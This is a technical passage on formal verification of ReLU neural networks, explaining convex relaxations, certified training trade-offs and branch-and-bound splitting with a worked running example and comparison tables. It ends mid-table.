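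A verifier that relies on these bounds now counts three unstable neurons and eight possible patterns, although only four occur. If it splits on the new neuron, the "active" subproblem contains no inputs, but the merged bounds don't show that it is empty. Star enumeration avoids this because it fixes the branches of z1 and z2 before it reaches z3, and an exact test on each of the four resulting stars shows that z3 is negative. The merged analysis could also show this by splitting on the earlier neurons first, since the bound on y falls to 2 once both branches are fixed.

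The false branch also loosens the output bounds. With the best slopes, the computed bounds on z3 are -2.5 and 0.5, and the upper line of its triangle gives h3 ≤ y/6 ≤ (x1 + 2)/6. This allows h3 to be as large as 0.5, although it is always 0. If the second layer had 50 such neurons and the network's output was their sum, the upper bound would be 25 and the true value 0. Intervals would give 75, because their upper bound on each z3 is 1.5.

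The example also shows why α-CROWN can improve on a linear program with fixed bounds. CROWN's default slopes give y ≥ -2, which makes the lower bound on z3 -4.5. The upper line is then h3 ≤ (y + 2)/10 ≤ (x1 + 4)/10, which is 0.4 at x1 = 0. Optimising the slopes in the first layer raises the lower bound on y to 0 and lowers the upper bound on h3 at x1 = 0 to 0.33. The neuron still appears unstable after this small improvement.

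These errors compound in deeper networks. The area of a neuron's triangle is -lu/2, so looser bounds in one layer produce larger triangles in the next, which loosen later bounds further. Zonotopes and backward bounds pass through affine layers without loss, so their error comes only from neurons that are unstable or appear to be. Intervals also lose precision in the affine layers, which makes them particularly weak on deep networks that were not trained for interval bounds.

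### Harder queries or weaker answers

When a symbolic executor merges two states exactly, later queries become harder, but their answers remain correct and conclusive. Exact formulas for networks are also harder to solve. In the running example, the mixed-integer solver needed five linear programs to prove y ≤ 2.5. CROWN finds its bound with a few additions and no linear programs, but this bound, y ≤ 3, leaves the property undecided.

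Once α-CROWN has found the optimal slopes, running it for longer doesn't tighten the bounds, whereas an exact solver that is still searching may finish if given more time.

The lost precision matters less when the property's limit is far above the network's true maximum output. CROWN would prove y ≤ 3.5 immediately, and intervals would prove y ≤ 4.5. The ACAS Xu limit of 1500, which star enumeration had so much trouble verifying, is far above the maximum output of network 1-1. A verifier that merges branches can finish such instances quickly and spend its time on those with small margins.

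### Training networks that are easier to merge

In most of this research, the goal is to prove that an image classifier keeps giving the correct label when an attacker changes every pixel slightly. A merged analysis loses less precision on some networks than on others, and training can affect how much it loses. Certified training includes some of the verifier's bounds in the training objective.

Interval training is the simplest version. For each training image, it uses intervals to compute the worst-case difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score. It then calculates the usual training loss as if all these worst cases happened together, which gives an upper bound on the loss that any attack could cause. Adjusting the weights to reduce this bound tends to produce networks on which intervals are unusually tight.

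ReLU stability training, which Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a penalty that is smaller when a neuron's bounds l and u have the same sign. Training therefore tends to leave fewer unstable neurons, meaning neurons with two possible branches. This helps exact verifiers as well as verifiers that merge patterns.

Adversarial training, by contrast, searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image. Since the search may miss the worst change, it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks often resist attacks well but are very hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network correctly labelled 72% of the test images even under a strong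 set of attacks. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images, allowing 1,000 seconds for each, and it proved none of them robust.

#### Why looser bounds train better networks

Interval training has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter relaxations exaggerate the worst case less. Baader and colleagues credit Jovanović and colleagues (2022) with identifying two properties that a training loss needs and that, among the relaxations compared, only intervals provide. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights never makes the loss jump. The other is suitable sensitivity, which concerns how the loss responds to changes in the weights.

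The running example shows how continuity can fail. CROWN's rule sets the slopes to 1 when u = -l, which gives a lower bound of -2 on y. Subtracting any tiny constant from both z1 and z2 makes u slightly smaller than -l, so the rule sets the slopes to 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. Gradient-based methods can't detect this jump in advance. The interval bounds, by contrast, change only by about the size of the constant.

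The problem therefore seems to be that tighter bounds are hard to optimise, and training methods that handle them better might produce better networks. Such methods have a limit, though, because Baader and colleagues also prove that for some simple functions no choice of weights makes the triangle relaxation exact. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that training usually uses IBP, while the verifiers that check the finished network use tighter linear bounds and split neurons where necessary.

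#### The current trade-off with accuracy

Pure interval training makes networks easy to verify but noticeably less accurate on unaltered images. The best recent methods therefore mix it with adversarial training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 - w)·(adversarial loss) + w·(interval loss),

where w is between 0 and 1. Another, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole set of allowed changes. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the damage an attack could do, but this doesn't make the final guarantee any weaker, because the proof comes from the verifier that runs after training.

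Melis and colleagues tested eight values of w, from 0.0005 to 0.05, in their own mixed method on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. As w fell, accuracy on unaltered images rose. The share of images with a proof also rose at first, then dropped sharply. A small amount of interval training seems to be enough to keep a network verifiable, but too little makes proofs much rarer.

Their method, AD-CERT, starts from an adversarially trained network, the teacher. A second network, the student, receives attacked images and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to the originals, while also minimising the interval loss. The table compares students with their teachers and with networks that other researchers trained by intervals alone. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that the network predicts the correct label under every allowed change.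 Change sizes are in units of 1/255, which is one brightness level.

| Images and allowed change | Interval training: accuracy | Certified | AD-CERT: accuracy | Certified | Teacher: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 73.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% | 46.78% |

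AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy on each of these tests among the ReLU methods that Melis and colleagues compare. Its advantage over intervals alone is large for small changes but only about half a percentage point for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On that test, AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is nearly 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's. SortNet, which has a different architecture that limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy there. The difficulty at 8/255 may therefore come partly from ReLU networks themselves, as De Palma also suspects.

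The leading ReLU methods perform similarly. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but the student imitates the teacher's last hidden layer instead of its output probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist reached 64.60% certified accuracy, half a point below AD-CERT, and 81.55% ordinary accuracy, which is higher than AD-CERT's. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy was only 59.80%. They acknowledge that more tuning, including of the teacher, might narrow that gap, so the published figures are probably the fairer comparison.

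Larger problems remain difficult. De Palma also tested CC-Dist on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with changes of up to one brightness level. On average, the networks classified 28.62% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 14.12%.

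## Can a merged description be made exact without splitting?

No method in the last comparison proved a tighter bound than y ≤ 3 in the running example, even though the true maximum is 2. They all relax one neuron at a time, which limits their precision. A verifier can get past this limit by merging the branches of several neurons together. With one hidden layer, this can remove the error completely, but the computation required grows exponentially. In deeper networks, even unlimited computation for each layer does not guarantee exact bounds.

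### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) studies every relaxation that bounds each activation function separately, with a convex function below and a concave function above. For a ReLU with given input bounds l and u, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle, so none of the others can give tighter bounds than the triangle's linear program.

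Some other verifiers solve a dual problem. They attach a multiplier to each constraint, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that even when the dual starts from the exact ReLU constraints, its bound is no tighter than the triangle's. Once the multipliers are fixed, the dual minimises a linear function of each neuron's input z and output h, and such a function has the same minimum over the two branches of a ReLU as over the triangle around them.

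To measure the limit, Salman and colleagues also needed the tightest l and u that the triangle allows, so they solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before bounding the output. α-CROWN can find tighter bounds than a linear program with fixed l and u, but not tighter than this procedure. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

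The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gave the range for the true value. The fast bound comes from a dual method that solves no linear programs.

| Training and allowed pixel change | True robust error | Best single-neuron bound | Fast bound |
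|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Robust, using the fast bound, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Robust, using the fast bound, 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the adversarially trained network at 0.1, the fast bound was at least 37 percentage points too high, and the best possible single-neuron relaxation lowered it by fewer than 10 points. The gap was small only for networks whose training had made them easy to bound. At 0.3, the relaxation was almost exact, but the network it was tested on misclassified 39% of the images before any attack.

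Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest input change that a network provably tolerates, using ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the proved values were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack. Part of that gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that would have succeeded.

Some of the error arises because the triangle uses only the range of each neuron's input. Together, these ranges form a box that contains combinations of inputs the previous layer never produces.

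### Enumerating a few neurons, then merging them

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, proposed relaxing k neurons of a layer jointly. The method, implemented in a verifier called kPoly, enumerates paths on a small scale and then merges them:

1. Choose k unstable neurons in the same layer.
2. Use a fast method such as DeepPoly to bound sums and differences of their inputs, as well as each input alone.
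3. Cut the resulting region into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of branches, and set each neuron's output to 0 or z accordingly.
4. Compute the convex hull of the pieces, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.
5. Add the hull's inequalities to the linear program and continue with a single set.

In the running example, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 - z2 = 2·x2, so both the sum and the difference lie between -2 and 2. Together, these bounds say that |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which describes a diamond. The signs of z1 and z2 cut the diamond into four triangles that meet at the origin. The outputs are linear on each triangle, so the hull needs only the five corners:

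| z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every point of the hull is a weighted average of these corners, so y ≤ 2. This bound is exact, and it proves y ≤ 2.5 without any case splitting in the search. The separate triangles lack the inequality 2·h1 + 2·h2 - z1 - z2 ≤ 2, which Singh and colleagues derive for a network with the same first layer.

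Now suppose the verifier uses only the bounds -2 ≤ z1 ≤ 2 and -2 ≤ z2 ≤ 2. In this box, z1 does not restrict z2, so the joint hull is the two separate triangles combined. The bound is again y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The hull contains the corners z = (2, 2) and z = (-2, -2), where the outputs are (2, 2) and (0, 0). Mixing them in the proportions three to one gives z = (1, 1) and y = 3. The input (1, 0) produces z = (1, 1), so this point is feasible in the linear program, although no input produces either corner. Adding z1 + z2 ≤ 2 after taking the hull would not exclude the point, because it satisfies that constraint.

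The tighter bound also removes the false branch described in the previous section, because the verifier can now prove that the later neuron with input y - 2.5 is always inactive.

### The cost of larger groups

A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ pieces, and its hull lies in 2k dimensions, one for each input and output. Singh and colleagues allow coefficients of -1, 0 and 1 in the sums, which gives 3ᵏ - 1 inequalities. Three neurons therefore have up to eight pieces, with 26 inequalities and six dimensions, while five neurons have up to 32 pieces, with 242 inequalities and ten dimensions. Exact hull algorithms can also take time exponential in the dimension. For a group of five, kPoly therefore computes the hulls of all ten subsets of three neurons and combines their inequalities.

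*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made the hulls much faster to compute by adding one output at a time. For two neurons, it first pairs the pieces that differ only in the sign of z2, adds h2 and merges each pair in three dimensions. It then adds h1 and merges the two remaining sets in four dimensions. Its hull algorithm runs in polynomial time for a given pair of sets and is exact in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions it may return a slightly larger set, which makes the result less precise but still sound.

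For four ReLUs, standard hull computation took several minutes per group, while PRIMA took less than 50 milliseconds. Even so, Müller and colleagues found that many overlapping groups of three worked better than fewer large groups. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so PRIMA uses only some of them, chosen to limit overlap.

The next table gives the number of the first 1,000 test images for which each verifier proved robustness. The last column is an upper limit on this number for any verifier.

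| Network | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100, ordinary training | 160 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200, ordinary training | 259 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| Digits, large convolutional, robust training | 711 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial training | 359 | 399 | 446 | 482 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, robust training | 243 | 245 | 249 | 290 |

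The gains were largest on the normally trained networks, but those networks also had the most undecided images. On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly took about a second per image, kPoly took 464 seconds and PRIMA took 395.

Joint hulls don't account for all of these gains, because on the fully connected networks kPoly and PRIMA also used exact mixed-integer solving to tighten the second layer's bounds. In a cleaner comparison, on 100 images with a small convolutional network, kPoly verified 20 with separate triangles and 35 with joint groups. It verified 34 with randomly chosen groups, so the choice of neurons hardly mattered there.

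Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box containing all possible outputs of the network with eight layers of 200 neurons. Groups of three made this volume about 1.5 billion times smaller than separate triangles did. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so each output range became about eight times narrower on average. Groups of two made the ranges about five times narrower.

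PRIMA had mixed results against β-CROWN, a verifier that splits neurons. On one CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA verified 57 of 100 images and β-CROWN verified 43. On another, PRIMA verified 43 and β-CROWN 46. PRIMA ran its linear programs on CPUs while β-CROWN used a GPU, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint hulls.

### One neuron with all of its inputs

A verifier can also use a tighter relaxation than the triangle without grouping neurons. The triangle relates a neuron's output h to the single number z, but z is a weighted sum of several values from the layer before. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes the weighted sum and the ReLU together, so the bounds on h can depend on each of those values separately.

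In the running example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) can't exceed 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least -1. Similarly, h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2) can't exceed 1 - x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, again the exact answer. The triangle's upper line for h1 is the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so bounding h1 by both expressions is at least as tight everywhere.

Müller and colleagues included this method in their comparison under the name OptC2V. It verified 528 images on the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, slightly more than kPoly did, but took nearly an hour per image.

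### Which functions can a relaxation analyse exactly?

Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one of them and loose on another. Baader and colleagues asked whether every continuous piecewise linear function, the kind ReLU networks compute, has at least one network that a given relaxation analyses exactly. The analysis is exact if the computed output range equals the true range for every input box. The table shows which functions of one input have such a network.

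| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly with one fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Joint hull of a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result in the last row follows from writing a piecewise linear function of one input as a linear function plus one weighted ReLU for each bend. This needs only one hidden layer, and the output is linear in that layer's values. A linear function reaches its extremes over a convex hull at points of the original set, so taking the hull does not widen the output range.

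This argument applies to any network with one hidden layer and any number of inputs. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so the argument also implies that the hull of a whole layer is hard to compute in general.

With two inputs, the triangle fails on the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network computes max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). On the unit square, the triangle allows the ReLU to be 0.5 when x1 = x2 = 1, so the computed maximum is 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem:

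1. A finite network has finitely many linear regions. Somewhere on the line x1 = x2 there is therefore a small square in which every ReLU either keeps one branch or switches exactly on that line.
2. All the ReLUs that switch in this square depend on the single number x1 - x2. They can be combined, layer by layer, into a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x1 - x2), and this never loosens the triangle's bounds.
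3. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is the obvious one, which the triangle does not analyse exactly.

The exact maximum on a box is easy to find by hand, because the function increases in both inputs and so is largest at the upper corner. The theorem also concerns only exactness. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that for any continuous function and any permitted error, some ReLU network approximates the function so that even interval bounds are correct to within that error. But we can conclude little from this about a network that has already been trained.

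### The universal convex barrier

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, considered the strongest possible relaxation that works one layer at a time. It computes the exact convex hull of each whole layer, however long that takes, and passes the result to the next. They proved that for any input polytope with more than one point and any error T, there is a ReLU network on which the computed minimum is at least T below the true one. Likewise, there is a ReLU network on which the computed maximum is at least T above the true one.

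The proof constructs such a network with one input x between -1 and 1. The first hidden layer outputs u1 = ReLU(x + 1) and u2 = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u1, u2) moves along a bent line, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

2T·|u1 - 1| + 2T·|u2 - 0.5|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. On the bent line, this is never less than T. But the convex hull of the line also contains (1, 0.5), halfway between its ends, where the expression is 0. Constraints on later layers can't remove this point, because a sound relaxation of those layers has to allow every value it receives. The relaxation therefore reports a minimum of at most 0. Increasing T makes the error as large as desired.

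A stronger relaxation could take the hull of several consecutive layers together. If the hull covers the entire network, the bounds are exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues proved that covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is not enough for exact bounds. They separate the two parts of the example with layers that copy their input, adding so many that no single hull reaches both parts. The example has five layers, counting weighted sums and ReLUs separately. If each hull may cover 90% of the depth, adding 55 copying layers makes a network of 60, and each hull then covers at most 54, which is too few to span the copying layers.

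Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. The error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true output range. Versions of the result hold for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The theorem constructs a bad network for each relaxation, so it does not determine how large the error is on trained networks. A verifier could also easily delete the copying layers. The construction for one layer at a time is less artificial, since it needs only a bent set of values and a later layer that is sensitive to the gap inside the bend. Experiments would be needed to measure how often these conditions occur in trained networks.

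### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues showed that the layer-by-layer hull becomes exact if the verifier may replace the network with an equivalent one. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the output y over the input set. The new network ends with a clip,

m + ReLU(y - m) - ReLU(y - n),

which leaves every value between m and n unchanged. As y rises, the first ReLU grows at least as fast as the second, and their difference never exceeds n - m. These facts are linear inequalities, so they also hold on the convex hull. The clipped output therefore stays between m and n, however loose the bounds on y were.

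This does not give a verification method, because building the clip requires already knowing the answer. Clipping at the property's limit doesn't help either. In the running example, the verifier could cap y at 2.5, but the new network equals the old one only if y never exceeds 2.5, which is what the verifier has to prove.

Mao and colleagues contrast this theorem with the triangle's failure on the maximum function. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box, whereas the clip is built for one input set. Clipping also works with the triangle for a single set. In the running example, replacing y with y - q, where q = ReLU(y - 2), keeps the output at or below 2 because the triangle includes q ≥ y - 2. The same method gives the correct maximum of 1 for max(x1, x2) on the unit square.

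For the network that computes max(x1, x2) as x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2), the hull of a whole layer has the advantage of being exact on every box without a clip. On the unit square, it includes the inequality ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 - x2, so the output is at most 1. kPoly can't find this inequality for any k, because it groups only unstable neurons. This network has just one, and the inequality also involves the stable neuron that carries x2.

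### Partitioning the input set

The layer-by-layer hull is also exact if the values after each layer form a convex polytope, because a convex set is its own hull. If they don't, the verifier can divide the input set into convex pieces until every piece meets this condition, then combine the bounds. Dividing the inputs at x = 0 splits the bent line in the example into two straight segments, which removes the error.

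One of these pieces can cover several activation patterns. In the running example, the possible values of (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Because the triangle is convex, one piece is enough even though four patterns are feasible.

A joint relaxation can avoid exponentially many subproblems. A network can compute the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one after another, with d - 1 unstable neurons and 2ᵈ⁻¹ activation patterns. Mao and colleagues show that a joint relaxation bounds this network exactly, without splitting, on the box where every number lies between 0 and 1. The relaxation involves only one unstable neuron per layer, together with the layer's other inputs. Splitting neurons and running DeepPoly on each subproblem requires all 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases to get exact bounds.

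More generally, they prove that the worst-case number of pieces is never larger with the layer-by-layer hull than with a single-neuron relaxation. The comparison assumes that the single-neuron method continues until every neuron is stable, while the hull method stops once the values after every layer form a convex polytope. Practical verifiers can stop much earlier, as soon as a bound proves the property. The theorem is also about the number of pieces, not running time. Computing the hulls and testing whether a set of values is convex can both be very slow.

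## How does branch and bound decide what to split and what to leave merged?

The methods in the last section try to make a single merged description tight enough to decide the property. Most current verifiers instead accept a loose merged bound and split the problem only where that bound is inconclusive. This is branch and bound, which optimisation researchers have used since 1960. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and other early verifiers were special cases of it, so researchers could compare and recombine their parts.

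### The algorithm

The general algorithm finds a network's smallest output to within a chosen tolerance. Deciding a property is simpler, because the verifier knows the limit in advance:

1. Compute a merged bound on the output for the whole problem. If it proves the property, stop. Otherwise, put the problem on a list.
2. Pick a subproblem from the list and split it in two.
3. Bound the output on each part, and discard any part where the bound proves the property.
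4. Look for a counterexample in each remaining part, for instance by running the network on random inputs. If one turns up, the property fails.
5. Put the remaining parts on the list and return to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a subproblem as a partial assignment of branches to neurons. If the verifier has fixed k of n unstable neurons, the subproblem merges up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ activation patterns. The root of the search tree merges all the network's patterns, and a node with every neuron fixed covers just one.

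In the running example, the verifier has to prove y ≤ 2.5 and uses CROWN's bounds:

| Fixed branches | Bound on y | Its maximum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x1 + 2 | 3 | Split neuron 1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split neuron 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | Proved |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | Proved |

Where z1 ≤ 0, the verifier doesn't split neuron 2 because the merged bound is already tight enough. The search therefore has three leaves instead of four activation patterns. The mixed-integer solver took the same five steps earlier, but it solved a linear program at each one, whereas CROWN needs only a few additions.

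In the worst case, branch and bound is no better than enumeration. If the verifier can't prove the property from any merged bound, it keeps splitting until every leaf is a single pattern. By then it has computed 2ⁿ⁺¹ - 1 bounds for n unstable neurons, nearly twice the number of patterns.

The size of the tree depends heavily on the property's margin. Take ten copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The sum has 4¹⁰ feasible patterns, or about a million. Its true maximum is 20 and its root bound is 30. Splitting one copy into the three leaves above lowers the bound by 1. The root bound is enough to prove a limit of 30. For a limit of 25, the verifier must resolve five copies along every path, which takes 3⁵ = 243 leaves. For a limit of 20, it must resolve all ten, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves. Bunel and colleagues saw the same effect when they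 varied the margin on small test networks. Properties that held or failed by a wide margin were easy, and those close to the limit were much harder.

### Using the split in the bound

Fixing a neuron's branch removes its relaxation, because the output h is now exactly 0 or exactly z. It also restricts the inputs to those that satisfy z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, respectively. A linear program can use both facts, but CROWN doesn't use the input restriction, because its last step maximises a linear function over the whole input box.

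The restriction made no difference in the table above, but it does if the verifier has to bound y + x1 + x2 instead. On the branch z1 ≤ 0, CROWN gives

y + x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which reaches 3 at the input (1, 1). But z1 is 2 at that input, so it doesn't belong to this branch.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the restriction back with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z1 is never positive on this branch, subtracting β·z1 can only increase the expression. A bound on the larger expression is also a bound on the original:

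y + x1 + x2 ≤ (1.5 - β)·x1 + (0.5 - β)·x2 + 1.

With β = 0, this is CROWN's bound, and its maximum is 3. With β = 1, the maximum falls to 2, which the branch reaches at (1, -1). Any β from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the same maximum, but β = 2 raises it back to 3.

Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so β-CROWN can optimise β with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for slopes, and stop after any step. The multipliers add one term per split neuron to the backward pass, so a pass takes about as long as before. Wang and colleagues proved that, with l and u fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the triangle linear program with the split constraints included. As with α-CROWN, optimising the bounds of hidden neurons at the same time can give a tighter bound than that linear program. Neurons in the same layer share slopes and multipliers for this, because giving each hidden neuron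 its own would create too many variables.

Multipliers also make the search complete. Suppose the verifier has fixed both neurons of the running example as inactive. The expression y + x1 + x2 then equals x1 + x2, which is never positive on the triangle where both neurons are inactive. CROWN still maximizes over the whole square and gets 2, so it could not prove an upper limit of 1, and no neurons would be left to split. Setting the first neuron's multiplier β to 1 gives the correct maximum of 0.

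Some combinations of branches contain no inputs, and multipliers can reveal this too. If the first layer also has a neuron with input v = -x1 - x2 - 0.5, then z1 and v can each be positive or negative over the square, but they can't both be positive because they always add up to -0.5. On the subproblem with z1 ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds β(z1 + v) = -0.5β to the upper bound. The bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can soon discard the subproblem. Plain CROWN can't detect such contradictions, so a complete verifier built on it needs a linear programming solver for them.

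### Many loose bounds or a few tight ones?

A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation on a lot of data at once. Subproblems fit this well because they share network weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes and multipliers. A verifier can batch many subproblems and bound them all in one backward pass. Xu and colleagues, who developed α-CROWN, used this approach on parallel hardware with bounds that take little compute, and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the time.

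If a method with tighter bounds takes r times as long per subproblem, it saves time only if it makes the tree more than r times smaller. Wang and colleagues give figures for 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, allowing an hour for each. The verifiers in this table all choose neurons with the same rule, BaBSR, which is explained in the part after next.

| Bounding method | Subproblems, on average | Seconds, on average | Timeouts |
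|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle linear program | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Tighter than the triangle, on a GPU | 12,005 | 382 | 7% |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |

These averages work out to about 2.3 seconds per subproblem for the linear program, 32 milliseconds for the tighter relaxation and less than half a millisecond for β-CROWN. β-CROWN processed about 42 times as many subproblems as the tighter relaxation, but processed each one about 70 times as fast.

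β-CROWN needs smaller trees for a proof than the table suggests. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the six timeouts account for 216 of the 226 seconds, so most of the half a million subproblems probably come from searches that never finished. On the same assumption, the properties that β-CROWN solved took about 11 seconds each, compared with about 140 for the tighter relaxation. The times for the other two methods come from their own developers, so hardware differences may account for part of the gap.

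An earlier comparison favored tight bounds. In 2017, Bunel and colleagues tested a verifier that used linear programming to recompute every neuron's bounds l and u after each split. It took 1.8 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and 1.5 milliseconds for Planet, another early solver. Even so, it solved 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Its linear programming solver was also faster than Reluplex's, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of two orders of magnitude in running time.

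The linear programs for ACAS Xu networks are small. A follow-up paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), tested a version with equally tight bounds on a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs. Given 100 seconds per property, this version solved none of a set of easy properties. A version with much looser hidden bounds did well on the same properties. The experiments ran on single processor cores, so the advantage of loose bounds on larger networks doesn't come only from GPUs.

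### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input set, such as by halving the range of one input. Each part is again a box, so no part is empty and the verifier needs no multipliers. Smaller input ranges also tighten the bounds l and u in every layer, whereas splitting a neuron often barely tightens the bounds in earlier layers.

In the running example, halving the range of x1 gives bounds of 1.33 for negative x1 and 2.67 for positive x1. Halving the positive part again gives 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof. This also takes three leaves, although the verifier never fixes a neuron and the last box still contains three of the four patterns.

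Input splitting can fail when the property holds with no margin. Neuron splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same three leaves as before. With input splitting, however small the box containing the corner (1, 1) gets, its bound stays slightly above 2 because z2 can still take both signs there, so the search never ends.

The number of inputs matters more in practice. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs gives 32 boxes, while doing the same for every pixel of a 784-pixel image gives about 10²³⁶. An image classifier also has far more neurons to split than inputs. On ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues found little difference between halving the longest side of the box and splitting neurons in a fixed order.

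The paper's best verifier chose which input to split by testing a halving of each input's range, computing a fast bound for both halves, and keeping the most promising split. On a sample of 20 ACAS Xu properties, it visited about a tenth as many subproblems as the version that always halved the longest side of the input region. But each split requires two bounds per input, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image, and on the digit classifier the method fell well behind a mixed-integer solver.

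Current tools choose what to split according to the problem. In the 2026 competition report, Ladner and colleagues write that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once, bounds the resulting subproblems with zonotopes, and processes them in batches on a GPU.

### Choosing the neuron

A verifier could bound both parts of every possible split and keep the best split, which optimisation researchers call strong branching. With thousands of unstable neurons, though, it would have to compute thousands of bounds to choose each split.

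The rule that Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2019, BaBSR, estimates the improvement instead. An unstable neuron loosens the output bound because the upper edge of its triangle lies above zero at z = 0, by -ul/(u - l). Fixing the neuron removes this excess. If the neuron's bias is zero and the output bound uses its upper edge, its score is

c·(-ul)/(u - l),

where c is the size of the coefficient that the backward pass gives the neuron's output. A further term estimates how the bias contributes. One backward pass supplies the coefficients for all the neurons, so scoring thousands of them takes hardly longer than scoring one.

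Both neurons in the running example score 1, and by symmetry either is a good choice. Tripling the first neuron's weight changes the output to 3·ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), which has a true maximum of 6 and a root bound of 7. The limit in this modified example is 6.5. The first neuron now scores 3 and the second still scores 1, so BaBSR splits the first.

| Neuron to split | Score | Bounds on the two parts | Leaves in the full proof |
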